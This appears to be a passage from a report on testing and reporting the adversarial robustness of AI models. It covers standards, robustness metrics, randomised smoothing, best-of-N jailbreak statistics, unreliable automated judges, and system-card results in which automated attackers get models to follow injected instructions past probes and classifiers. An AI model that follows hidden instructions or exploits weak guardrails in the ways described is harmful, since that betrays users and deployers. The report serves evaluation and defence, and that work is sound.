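Anyone citing these requirements should give the exact version. The AISVS Project (2025) labelled its draft "Version 1.0 (Working Draft)", and OWASP has since published a stable version 1.0, so "AISVS 1.0" could mean either. The chapter numbers have also changed. In August 2025, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* (2025) listed adversarial robustness as chapter 10 and privacy as chapter 11, but robustness is chapter 11 in the stable release. If a contract mentions only "chapter 11", an auditor could assess the wrong subject. OWASP recommends putting the version number before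 the requirement number for this reason.

CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282 has a separate subclause, 11.5.4, on "Attacker knowledge assumptions" in its part on adversarial testing. Other subclauses cover the choice of relevant attacks and test design, and a later one covers acceptance criteria. This separation is sensible because a provider can otherwise choose a convenient attacker without drawing attention to it.

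The introduction to prEN 18282 describes the aim as "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation" and offers no guarantee against every attack. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. A small provider might therefore replace a long adaptive test with a shorter one. It should then document which attackers the shorter test leaves out.

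### Worst-case attackers and everyday risk

Worst-case tests arguably exaggerate everyday risk. Few criminals have a model's weights, a cluster of processors and a team of researchers, and phishers got past a commercial detector with crude edits. Vassilev and colleagues describe black-box attacks as the most practical kind, because they need only the access that ordinary users have. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether a defence could be beaten, not how hard it was to beat, so their 96% success rate against MetaSecAlign does not predict how often real attacks would succeed. They also accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers, so a company that removed its filter after reading their paper might be worse off.

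The usual reply is that attackers learn and share their methods, so only the first one needs to be an expert. Kurakin and colleagues provide some direct evidence for this. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked another copy of itself without any saved strategies, the copy resisted in 91% of scenarios. Resistance fell to 73% when the attackers had a ready-made collection of strategies, and to 61% when they started with none but could save each new strategy that worked. For the stronger attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, the ready-made collection made almost no difference, but saving new strategies reduced resistance from 35% to 5%. Real criminals may share less readily than agents on the same team, but successful jailbreaks spread on social media.

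The weight the reply deserves depends on how much effort and risk each attempt involves for the attacker. Someone who wears a mask to fool an identity check has to prepare each attempt and may get caught, whereas an attacker can send an email with hidden instructions to a million people, and one successful wording may work on many of them. Adaptive testing therefore seems essential for an agent that reads email, while the owner of a staffed identity desk may learn more from a test with masks, wigs and printed photographs than from a white-box search.

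For most online systems, a buyer needs the results of both kinds of test. If 2% of known attacks on the helpdesk agent succeed, the agent can probably withstand people who copy old attacks. If two experienced testers then extract the secret key in three days, the buyer also knows how little work it would take to invent a new attack.

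## How a robustness score is calculated

Suppose a tester runs a classifier on 1,000 images and it labels 900 of them correctly. The tester then attacks the images within a fixed perturbation budget. The classifier still labels 450 of those 900 correctly, and it still mislabels the 100 images it originally got wrong.

### Six scores from one test

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
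| Robust accuracy | 450 of 1,000 | 45% |
| Accuracy among inputs first answered correctly | 450 of 900 | 50% |
| Attack success rate | 450 of 900 | 50% |
| Misclassification rate under attack | 550 of 1,000 | 55% |
| Drop in accuracy | 90% − 45% | 45 percentage points |

Two vendors could therefore report "accuracy under attack" of 45% and 50% for the same model and the same attack. The *Glossary* of HEART, an open-source library for testing models under attack, defines both figures. "Robust" accuracy is accuracy after an attack on all samples, or 45% here. "Adversarial" accuracy counts only the samples that the model predicted correctly before the attack, or 50% here.

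A separate glossary entry describes "Robust Accuracy" as accuracy on the adversarial examples that an attack created. The entry doesn't specify which inputs the attack started from. Under a definition such as NIST's, which counts only inputs that fool the model as adversarial examples, the figure would always be zero.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model labels 700 of the 1,000 images correctly before the attack and 420 after it. It scores better than the first model on adversarial accuracy (60% against 50%) and loses less accuracy under attack (28 points against 45), but it scores worse on robust accuracy (42% against 45%). Most buyers should prefer the first model, which labels more images correctly with or without an attack.

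An image that the model already gets wrong before the attack should count as a failure at any budget, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. If the attack happened to turn 20 of the 100 original errors into right answers, a program that simply counted right answers would report a robust accuracy of 47%, which is too high.

### ISO/IEC's thresholds

In the draft standard on statistical tests, ISO/IEC (2025) turns measurements like these into a pass or a fail. Three of its methods work this way:

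- Performance drop: the tester measures performance in expected and unexpected conditions, and the system passes if the difference is below a threshold.
- Failure rate: the tester counts the share of test cases that fail, such as sentences whose label changes when a program adds a random web address.
- Critical probability: the tester estimates how likely the system is to violate a required property, and compares the estimate with a maximum.

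In all three, the organisation must set the limit before the assessment. This stops a provider from finding a 45-point drop and then declaring 50 points acceptable. The rule is weakened, however, because a provider that sets no threshold at the start of a project can set one during development, after evaluating baseline performance.

A limit on the drop also favours models that start with low accuracy. A model whose accuracy falls from 50% to 40% would meet a 20-point limit that the example model fails, even though the example model gets more images right under attack.

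For adversarial robustness, the draft suggests measuring the misclassification rate (55% in the example) at a fixed maximum perturbation. The methods it says "can be used" include the one-step fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, but it doesn't require projected gradient descent, which is stronger. Suppose the one-step attack leaves 700 images correctly labelled and projected gradient descent leaves 450. A provider that allows at most 40% misclassification would pass with the first attack (30%) and fail with the second (55%). Both tests follow the draft, so the threshold means little if the provider can choose the attack.

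HEART handles this better. Its glossary has an entry for "attack failure", in which an attack finishes but performs badly, for example because it took too few steps. The entry makes the tester responsible for checking that the attack worked as expected. ISO/IEC could add a similar requirement, with a repeated attack as the minimum.

### Attacks and certificates

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it gets right under every change within the budget. An attack may miss some changes that cause errors, so a model that scores 45% under attack has a true robust accuracy of at most 45%. A stronger attack might lower the measured score to 40%.

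A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. If 450 of 1,000 test images survive an attack and a mathematical proof covers 300 of them, the true robust accuracy on this test set is between 30% and 45%. The other 150 images withstood the attack but might not withstand a better one.

For the toy spam filter, simple arithmetic is enough for a proof. The original email scores 0.5, and changing each feature by at most ε lowers the score by at most 8ε, so the filter is certain to flag the email under any budget below 0.0625. This arithmetic doesn't work for a deep network, because the effect of one change depends on the others.

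ISO/IEC (2023), the published standard on formal methods, sets out a general three-step procedure. The tester first describes the network as a mathematical model, then states the requirement precisely, for example that an image of a car keeps the label "car" under every rotation of up to 5 degrees. Finally, a program tries to prove that the network meets the requirement, and returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Only proofs count towards certified accuracy, because counting inconclusive results as passes would turn the lower bound into an upper bound.

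Some methods are exact and always determine whether a harmful change to an image exists, while others are conservative and may fail to certify an image even when there is no such change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported that exact methods had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks. In 2025 Vassilev and colleagues still listed scale, computing requirements and the limited range of supported operations as obstacles to formal verification.

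### How randomised smoothing works

Randomised smoothing avoids much of this difficulty by building a new classifier around the network. To classify an image, the new classifier adds random noise to many copies of it, has the network label each copy, and returns the most common label.

A small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and most of the cloud still covers the same images as before. If the network labels 90% of the copies "dog", a small shift can't bring "dog" below the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues calculated how large a shift is safe even for the least favourable network that fits these percentages:

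R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

R is the certified radius, measured by L2 distance, and σ is the strength of the noise. p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common label and the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. With the same σ, p₁ = 99% and p₂ = 1%, the radius is about 1.16.

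More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method certified 49% of test images as correctly labelled within a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, it certified 12%, with a clean accuracy of 44%.

A certificate of this kind leaves a good deal out:

- Other distances. On a 224 by 224 colour image, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers a change to every value only if each change is smaller than about a third of one brightness step. The common L∞ budget of 8/255 allows eight steps.
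- Other inputs. ISO/IEC warns that a local guarantee doesn't extend to other samples, so a new photograph needs a new certificate.
- Bad luck. Nobody can calculate p₁ and p₂ exactly for a neural network, so a program estimates them from a sample of noisy copies. The tester can make the chance of a false certificate very small, but not zero.
- The rest of the system. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so a company that deploys the network without the noise and the vote loses it. In its statistical draft, ISO/IEC also notes that moving a network to different hardware can change its numerical precision and affect its robustness.
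- Changes in the right answer. The proof shows that the label stays the same, even if the permitted change turns a 3 into an 8.

It also has nothing to offer against stickers, masks or hidden instructions, unless someone can describe those attacks as a bounded mathematical change.

### Repeated attempts

A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, so an attacker who fails can ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 2%, the chance rises to 18% after ten attempts and 87% after 100.

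"Attack success rate" is ambiguous because it usually means the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded, which depends on the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one. Over 392 attempts, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

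They also sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to an older Llama model, 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers highly random. They got at least one apparent success on 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak, using a different judge of success. Anyone who reports the best of many attempts should therefore also report the success rate from repeating the plain request the same number of times.

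The formula can be very inaccurate for a whole test set because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. In each row of this table, a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time on average.

| How the 2% arises | Requests that succeed at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 2% of the time | 87% |
| Half succeed 4% of the time, half never | 49% |
| Two in 100 always succeed, the rest never | 2% |

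A tester who tries each request only once can't tell these cases apart. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, dealt with this by making a moderate number of attempts on each request and fitting a curve to the spread of success rates. If A is the attack success rate after n attempts, their estimate for a larger number N is

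1 − (1 − A) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from the fitted curve. It is low when many requests almost never succeed. For example, if 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 84%. Giving every request the same chance would predict almost 100%. When Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict the result of 1,000, their average error was under two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a naive method.

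Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. In tests by Feng and colleagues against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A table of single-attempt results would rank these two attacks in the wrong order for an attacker who can try fifteen times.

Even for a single request, attempts may not be independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the formula predicts. If the model always gives the same answer to the same words, 100 identical attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. A provider might also close the attacker's account after the tenth try, which a test on a private copy of the model would not show.

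### Automated judges

With thousands of answers to judge, testers usually leave the work to a program, and its mistakes become part of the score.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three models. The attack's success rate was 96.0% according to a judge that looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers then read the 50 final answers that a separate scoring program had selected from one model. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

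Suppose a judge flags a share T of the truly harmful answers and, by mistake, a share F of the harmless ones. If the true success rate is a, the measured rate is on average

T × a + F × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. On the first system, the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed attacks as successes. On the second, it counts 90% and 30%. If a report gives only the judge's overall accuracy, readers can't rule out this kind of error.

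Repeating a request makes a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times, without any jailbreak. The phrase-matching judge reported success on every request and the language-model judge on half of them, although both had reported none when the model answered each request once. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic. The language-model judge's 50% probably includes both real failures and false alarms, which only human labels could separate.

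*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited automated judges using human labels for 6,642 answers. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, four judges performed only slightly better than chance on average. In one comparison, the researchers multiplied each attack's measured success rate by the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. The attack with the highest measured rate then had the lowest. That attack tried many variations, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same errors.

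The result is less damning than it sounds because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The sample also can't show how many harmful answers the flagging judge missed, and the researchers' correction can only lower a success rate. For a fair estimate, testers should have people label a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers for each model and attack.

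### The resilience gap

MLCommons, an association that develops AI benchmarks, measures jailbreak resistance with the resilience gap. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the share of safe answers to harmful requests without an attack minus the share for the same requests under attack. All 39 text systems tested scored lower under attack, and their average share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a gap of about 20 percentage points.

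Using the same requests and judge for both measurements is sensible, but it removes the judge's errors only if they are equally common in both, and they probably weren't. On a labelled sample of answers to attack prompts, the judge wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe answers and missed 17.1% of the unsafe ones. At that false-alarm rate, it would have flagged about 30% of the answers from a perfectly safe system, yet it flagged only 20% of the answers to ordinary requests. Its false-alarm rate must have been lower on ordinary requests, so part of the gap between the two measurements may come from the judge.

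If the error rates from the sample held for the whole benchmark, the true rate under attack would be about 19%, not the 40% that the judge flagged. The sample was small and may not have been representative, so 19% is no better an estimate than 40%. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge wasn't accurate enough for a final version of the benchmark. In a later description of its methods, MLCommons (2026) recommends checking judges separately for each family of attacks. Judges also need to be checked on ordinary requests.

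Like any pooled score, the gap also depends on the mix of attacks. The benchmark gives each tactic equal weight, so if one tactic lowers the safe rate by 50 points and nine others do nothing, the average gap is 5 points. A real attacker who knew this would use only the first tactic. Goel and colleagues note that weak tactics dampen the score and state that the score isn't an assessment of risk. It would help to also report the share of requests on which at least one tactic succeeded. The benchmark already records the results needed, though more tactics would create more chances for a false alarm.

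An unsafe system can also have a small gap. A drop from 60% to 55% is smaller than a drop from 95% to 80%, so a buyer needs both rates as well as the difference.

### What zero successes can show

A robust accuracy of 45% measured on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points at the 95% confidence level. The margin grows to about 14 points for a result of 50% measured on 50 requests. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that the differences between their attacks are statistically significant, and many of the smaller ones could be due to chance.

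A result of zero successful attacks also has a margin of error. If the true success rate were 1%, a tester would still see no successes in 300 independent trials about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. For an assistant that reads a million malicious emails a year, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 successful attacks. As a rule of thumb, after n trials without a success, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. A provider that chose a critical probability of 0.1% under ISO/IEC's draft would therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support it, unless it used a simulation method designed to find rare failures.

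The trials have to be independent for this to work. A tester who tries 30 requests ten times each has 300 trials but learns little about other requests. Even if up to about 10% of all requests always succeed, a sample of 30 might contain none of them.

More trials reduce only sampling error. If the tester in the first example used 100,000 images instead of 1,000, the margin of error would shrink from three percentage points to 0.3, but a one-step attack would still miss the same kinds of failure. Likewise, the 1% limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the 300 tested. If those came from last year's public collection of jailbreaks, the limit doesn't apply to newly written jailbreaks.

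## What a published robustness claim has to state

A vendor could claim "the model is 95% robust" after very different tests. In coding tasks, an automated attacker got Claude Opus 4.5 to follow hidden instructions on 4.7% of first attempts. The testing firm Promptfoo measured a baseline jailbreak success rate of 4.3% for GPT-5.2. Both models resisted about 95% of the attacks, but Claude had to ignore instructions from a third party, while GPT-5.2 had to refuse requests from its user.

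Both figures rose when the attacker kept trying. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the success rate against Opus 4.5 rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63.0% after 100. Another VentureBeat article reports that Promptfoo's success rate against GPT-5.2 reached 78.5% in conversations of several turns. Newer models have replaced both of these, but a buyer could misread a new score in the same way.

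### The context a claim needs

The table lists what a claim should state, using the helpdesk agent that reads screenshots as a made-up example.

| What to state | Example | Mistake a reader can make without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version and active defences | Version 3.2, upload filter on | Crediting the model with the filter's work |
| Input types and data | Screenshots from 40 support cases not used in training | Assuming that the test covered voice calls |
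| Allowed changes | Any text or picture in the screenshot | Taking a test with faint noise for a test with readable text |
| Maintained property | The agent keeps the secret key | Assuming that it also helped the customer |
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows about the filter, hasn't seen its weights | Expecting the same result against an insider |
| Attack methods and effort | Two experienced testers for two weeks | Taking a replay of old attacks for a search for new ones |
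| Attempts | 300 per case | Taking a first-attempt rate for the rate after hundreds |
| Scoring rule | A case fails if the key appears in any reply | Comparing a share of cases with a share of attempts |
| Clean performance | Solves 92% of ordinary requests | Admiring an agent that refuses everything |
| Uncertainty | Two of 40 cases failed, so the true rate could be about 1% to 17% | Taking a chance difference for an improvement |
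| Date | November 2026 | Assuming that the test included attacks invented later |

A vendor can state a robustness claim in a few lines and put the remaining details in a linked report. The claim could read, "In November 2026, version 3.2 of the agent, with its upload filter on, did not reveal the secret key in 38 of 40 support cases. Two testers who knew about the filter had 300 attempts at each case. The agent solved 92% of ordinary requests."

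Some products remove this context on purpose. Knogin, which sells software for testing models under attack, advertises "a single robustness score plus an accuracy delta" that auditors and other non-specialists can read at a glance. Such a score is convenient for tracking one model across repeated runs of the same test, but an auditor who sees only the number can't tell whether the attack was a one-step search or a month of work.

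Claims that one model is more robust than another need the same details. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. That could mean the attack success rate fell from 40% to 20% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, and a buyer might care much more about the first drop.

### A RobustBench entry

Entries on RobustBench, the leaderboard for image classifiers, come closest to giving all the information a robustness claim needs concisely. The entry for a model that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues published in 2024 lists a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

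The leaderboard entry and rules together specify the dataset, the budget (an L∞ distance of 8/255), the attack (AutoAttack), the network's design and whether its developers used extra training data. The property to be maintained is the original label. Anyone can download the model and repeat the test, so a reader doesn't have to trust the developers. The leaderboard generally excludes models with random components because AutoAttack can be unreliable on them.

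The entry gives no margin of error, but a reader can calculate it. With 10,000 test images, the margin is about ±0.9 percentage points, so a rival scoring 73.9% wouldn't be clearly better.

AutoAttack isn't tailored to each new defence, so a better attack could lower the figure. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would also reach only about 90% accuracy on attacked images, because some attacks change a picture until it no longer matches its original label.

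A buyer can conclude that the model gets at most about 74% of these photographs right against the most damaging faint noise within the budget. The entry is not evidence of how accurate the model is on larger photographs or against stickers or crops.

### A system card's prompt-injection results

Frontier developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, describes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained it on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, then built a stronger version with longer training and more varied attacks.

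Anthropic ran the tests with and without probes, which check tool call results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In every row of the table, the model used extended thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before answering.

| Attacker | Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Shade | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
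| Older Shade | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Older Shade | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Newer Shade | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Newer Shade | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Newer Shade | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker and much less safe against the newer one. The result also depends on which score is reported. With probes on, 87% of the newer attacker's attempts on Fable 5.1 failed, but it eventually broke 90% of the scenarios. A vendor or a rival could report whichever figure suited it.

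The name "Fable 5.1" is also slightly misleading here, because another model gave most of the answers. When a classifier flags a request as possible hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the newer test without probes, this happened with about 64% of requests. Every successful attack in that test came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

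The 2,826 requests don't show that Fable 5.1 alone would have resisted everything. They aren't a fair sample, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks and left the easier ones. Users get the whole combination, so for a product that runs the probes, the relevant figure is 12.80%.

Anthropic states more here than most vendors do, including the version, the defences, the attacker's training, the number of attempts and two ways of counting. It omits some items on the list, including the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with these defences on and the computing power behind the newer attacker. The tables also highlight the best scores without allowing for the margin of error.

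A reader may conclude that an attacker who can practise on these coding tasks and try 200 times will usually succeed. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model, since real attackers rarely know the target in such detail and repeated attempts may get them detected. That's reasonable, and the success rate in ordinary use is probably far lower, but this test doesn't measure that rate.

### A guardrail that stopped every attack

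Anthropic makes a stronger claim for auto mode, a guardrail in its agent products. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In 110 browser scenarios in Claude Cowork, with ten attempts at each, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on. Without safeguards, 29 attempts succeeded across ten scenarios.

Although no attack succeeded in the test, the usual rule of thumb for zero results implies that attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios. This figure is based on the number of scenarios rather than the number of attempts, because the ten attempts at each scenario aren't independent trials.

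The attacks were also fixed. The testers developed them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them, so nobody had designed them to get past auto mode. Anthropic warns in the same card that fixed collections of attacks "can provide a false sense of security". An earlier model, Fable 5, failed once with auto mode on, after Opus 4.8 had taken over the session. Fable 5.1 also hands some sessions to Opus 4.8.

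No customer starts from the table's unprotected figure, because Claude Cowork always runs the probes, even with auto mode off. To find out what auto mode adds, a buyer would need a result with the probes alone. The buyer would also want to know how often auto mode blocks something the user wanted, which the browser results don't cover.

The result shows that the product stopped this collection of attacks, not that the problem is solved. That is still useful to know, because many real attackers copy old attacks. An earlier result of zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in such scenarios, and it covers only browsers. In coding tasks, the newer Shade later broke all 40 scenarios against Opus 5, even with probes on, as the table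 above shows.

Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a sensible caution about its own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The card opens with a dated log of such changes. Other vendors could include one too, so that readers who quote a revised card can say which version they are quoting.

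### When two developers' figures look alike

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average attack success rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol when attackers hide instructions in content that an agent reads. Opus 5's rate against the older Shade was 2.68%. On a direct comparison of the two rates, Opus 5 appears slightly more robust.

These figures don't support ranking the two models, because the only useful similarity between the tests is that both count successful attempts. OpenAI averaged its figure over its own test environments, while Anthropic's comes from 40 coding scenarios and an attacker trained on them. Against the newer Shade, the figure for Opus 5 would be 90.93%, and the comparison would be reversed.

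Even one developer's figures for one model can differ widely. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when the attack came directly from the user. An advertisement for this model could truthfully use either "resists 99.95% of prompt injections" or "resists 96.23% of prompt injections".

A shared benchmark is better. Gray Swan runs one with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which it selected from public competitions because they worked on several models. The chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer. For most of the rest, it was between 24% and 53%.

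The conditions still weren't identical. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but with the classifiers that hand requests to another model. It tested competing models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Any such safeguards would have helped the competing models, so they can't explain Claude's lead. Fable 5.1's rate was above its average, at 4.1%, in tasks where it operated a computer's graphical interface.

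Benchmarks also change. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, but the September card lists 4.8%. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results and began to include answers from substitute models. A reader comparing the two scores might think that Opus 5 had become less robust.

The figures needed for a comparison often don't exist. In an earlier survey of three developers, VentureBeat found that only one published results for repeated attempts. The same developer was the only one to publish results both with and without safeguards.

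### What the frameworks require

The AI Act does the most to give customers this information. Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk system must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that a customer can expect. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. Article 15 requires the instructions to declare the accuracy metrics.

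The Act doesn't prescribe a format for the robustness figure, and a customer would learn very little from "robustness: 95%". To properly meet the duty to describe circumstances, a provider would have to cover several rows of the list, such as the types of input and the attacks that the test left out.

These articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and a year later to AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Anyone drafting a contract should check these dates against the latest consolidated text of the Act.

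CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282 would add detail for cybersecurity. It has a subclause on acceptance criteria and a clause on documentation, which has separate parts for circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and testing, and instructions for use. The instructions for use matter most to a customer, because a provider can keep the other documentation in its own files.

ISO/IEC's draft on statistical tests requires an organisation to document more of the context list than any of the other frameworks:

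- the intended domain of use, and whether the test stays inside it
- the robustness objectives and the metrics for measuring them
- the thresholds, with reasons for choosing them
- the design of the datasets, with the criteria and tools used to select, generate or alter the data

If the testers split the data into parts, they must justify the split. Otherwise a provider could, for example, divide road-sign images by weather and focus mostly on the sunny ones. The draft also requires testing each change alone and in meaningful combinations, such as fog at night.

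OWASP's checklist requires evidence that an assessor can inspect. The working draft of its robustness chapter, *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, requires documented and reproducible procedures for hardening a model. A team that uses a detector of unusual inputs must measure and document the detector's false-positive rate, which covers part of the row on clean performance. For classifiers with a security function, such as fraud detectors, the draft also requires separate miss rates under attack for different groups of inputs. A classifier that misses 5% of attacks overall might miss 30% of those in one language. All three requirements are level 2, so a product that meets only level 1 may have none of this evidence.

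A provider could satisfy the ISO/IEC draft and OWASP's checklist and still publish only "95% robust" on its website, because they call for the context to be documented, not published. Buyers who want that context therefore have to ask for it, preferably in the contract.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

A vendor might object that this much detail would help attackers, and some evidence supports this. Nasr and colleagues' search beat the MELON defence more often when it had a full description of it, and a ready-made collection of strategies helped the weaker of Kurakin and colleagues' attackers. A detector's exact threshold would also help, because an attacker could tone down an injection until it just passed.

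Most of the items on the list would barely help an attacker, though. Knowing a helpdesk agent's clean performance, its margin of error or the date of its test doesn't help anyone break into it. A few items are more revealing, and attackers could learn from Anthropic's breakdown of the Gray Swan results, for example, to start with graphical interfaces. But they could probably discover that by trying, whereas a buyer who doesn't run attacks has no other way to find out.

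The sensible compromise is to publish the conditions and the results but withhold the attacks that still work. Anthropic's card roughly does this, describing where the attacks came from, how Gray Swan selected them and how often they succeeded, without reproducing them. Withholding the attacks also protects the test. If they were public, developers might train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a good score would then show only that the model had been trained on them.

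If a vendor withholds the attacks used in a test, outsiders can't check the score. An independent tester could receive the attacks in confidence, repeat a sample and publish the outcome. The vendor could release the attacks once it has fixed the weakness, if it can be fixed.

How much to withhold also depends on what the model protects. RobustBench's attack and models are public, which does little harm because nobody relies on its small-photograph classifiers for security. Publishing working injections against an agent that reads millions of people's email calls for much more caution. Even then, the danger lies in the wording of the attacks, so a vendor that also withholds their success rate is mainly protecting its sales.

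### When to test again

A score applies to the configuration that the testers used. CEN-CENELEC defines "configuration" to include system prompts, execution settings and integration settings as well as a model's parameters, so the configuration can change while the model stays the same.

Some of Gray Swan's test runs for earlier system cards were labelled "without thinking" but had used thinking, because a new default turned it on unless the tester set the option explicitly. In attacks by the newer Shade, without probes, turning thinking off raised the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 from 19.47% to 40.30% but lowered it against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 84.94%. A vendor can't assume that a setting that makes one model more robust will do the same for another.

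Several kinds of change call for a new test:

- A new model, including a new version of any model that takes over some requests.
- A change to a filter, probe or system prompt. OWASP's draft requires that teams can update security policies without redeploying the whole system, so a guardrail may change between releases. The draft also requires them to track policy versions, which lets a tester see which one a score belongs to.
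- A new tool, permission or input channel. An agent that has just gained the ability to send email can leak a secret in a way that the old test never tried.
- New hardware or lower numerical precision. ISO/IEC's draft recommends checking that the network still meets its earlier thresholds.
- A stronger attack.

The last item applies even if the vendor has changed nothing. The success rate against Opus 5 without probes was more than 30 times as high with the newer version of Shade as with the older one. Vendors therefore need a regular testing schedule as well as a list of triggers. ISO/IEC's draft requires an organisation to keep collecting representative data once a system is in use, and to test the system against the original thresholds as often as the risk warrants. If the system keeps learning, the organisation has to test it on both the old and the new data, so that a gain on one doesn't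 hide a loss on the other.

The adaptive test takes two weeks of expert work, so it would make sense to save it for changes to the defences, the model or the agent's powers. A program can run OWASP's jailbreak tests for model updates overnight.

Until a vendor has results for a new version, it should state which version its existing results describe. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026). The 12.80% figure is for Fable 5.1, so a company that has switched to Fable 5.2 needs the results in the new card.
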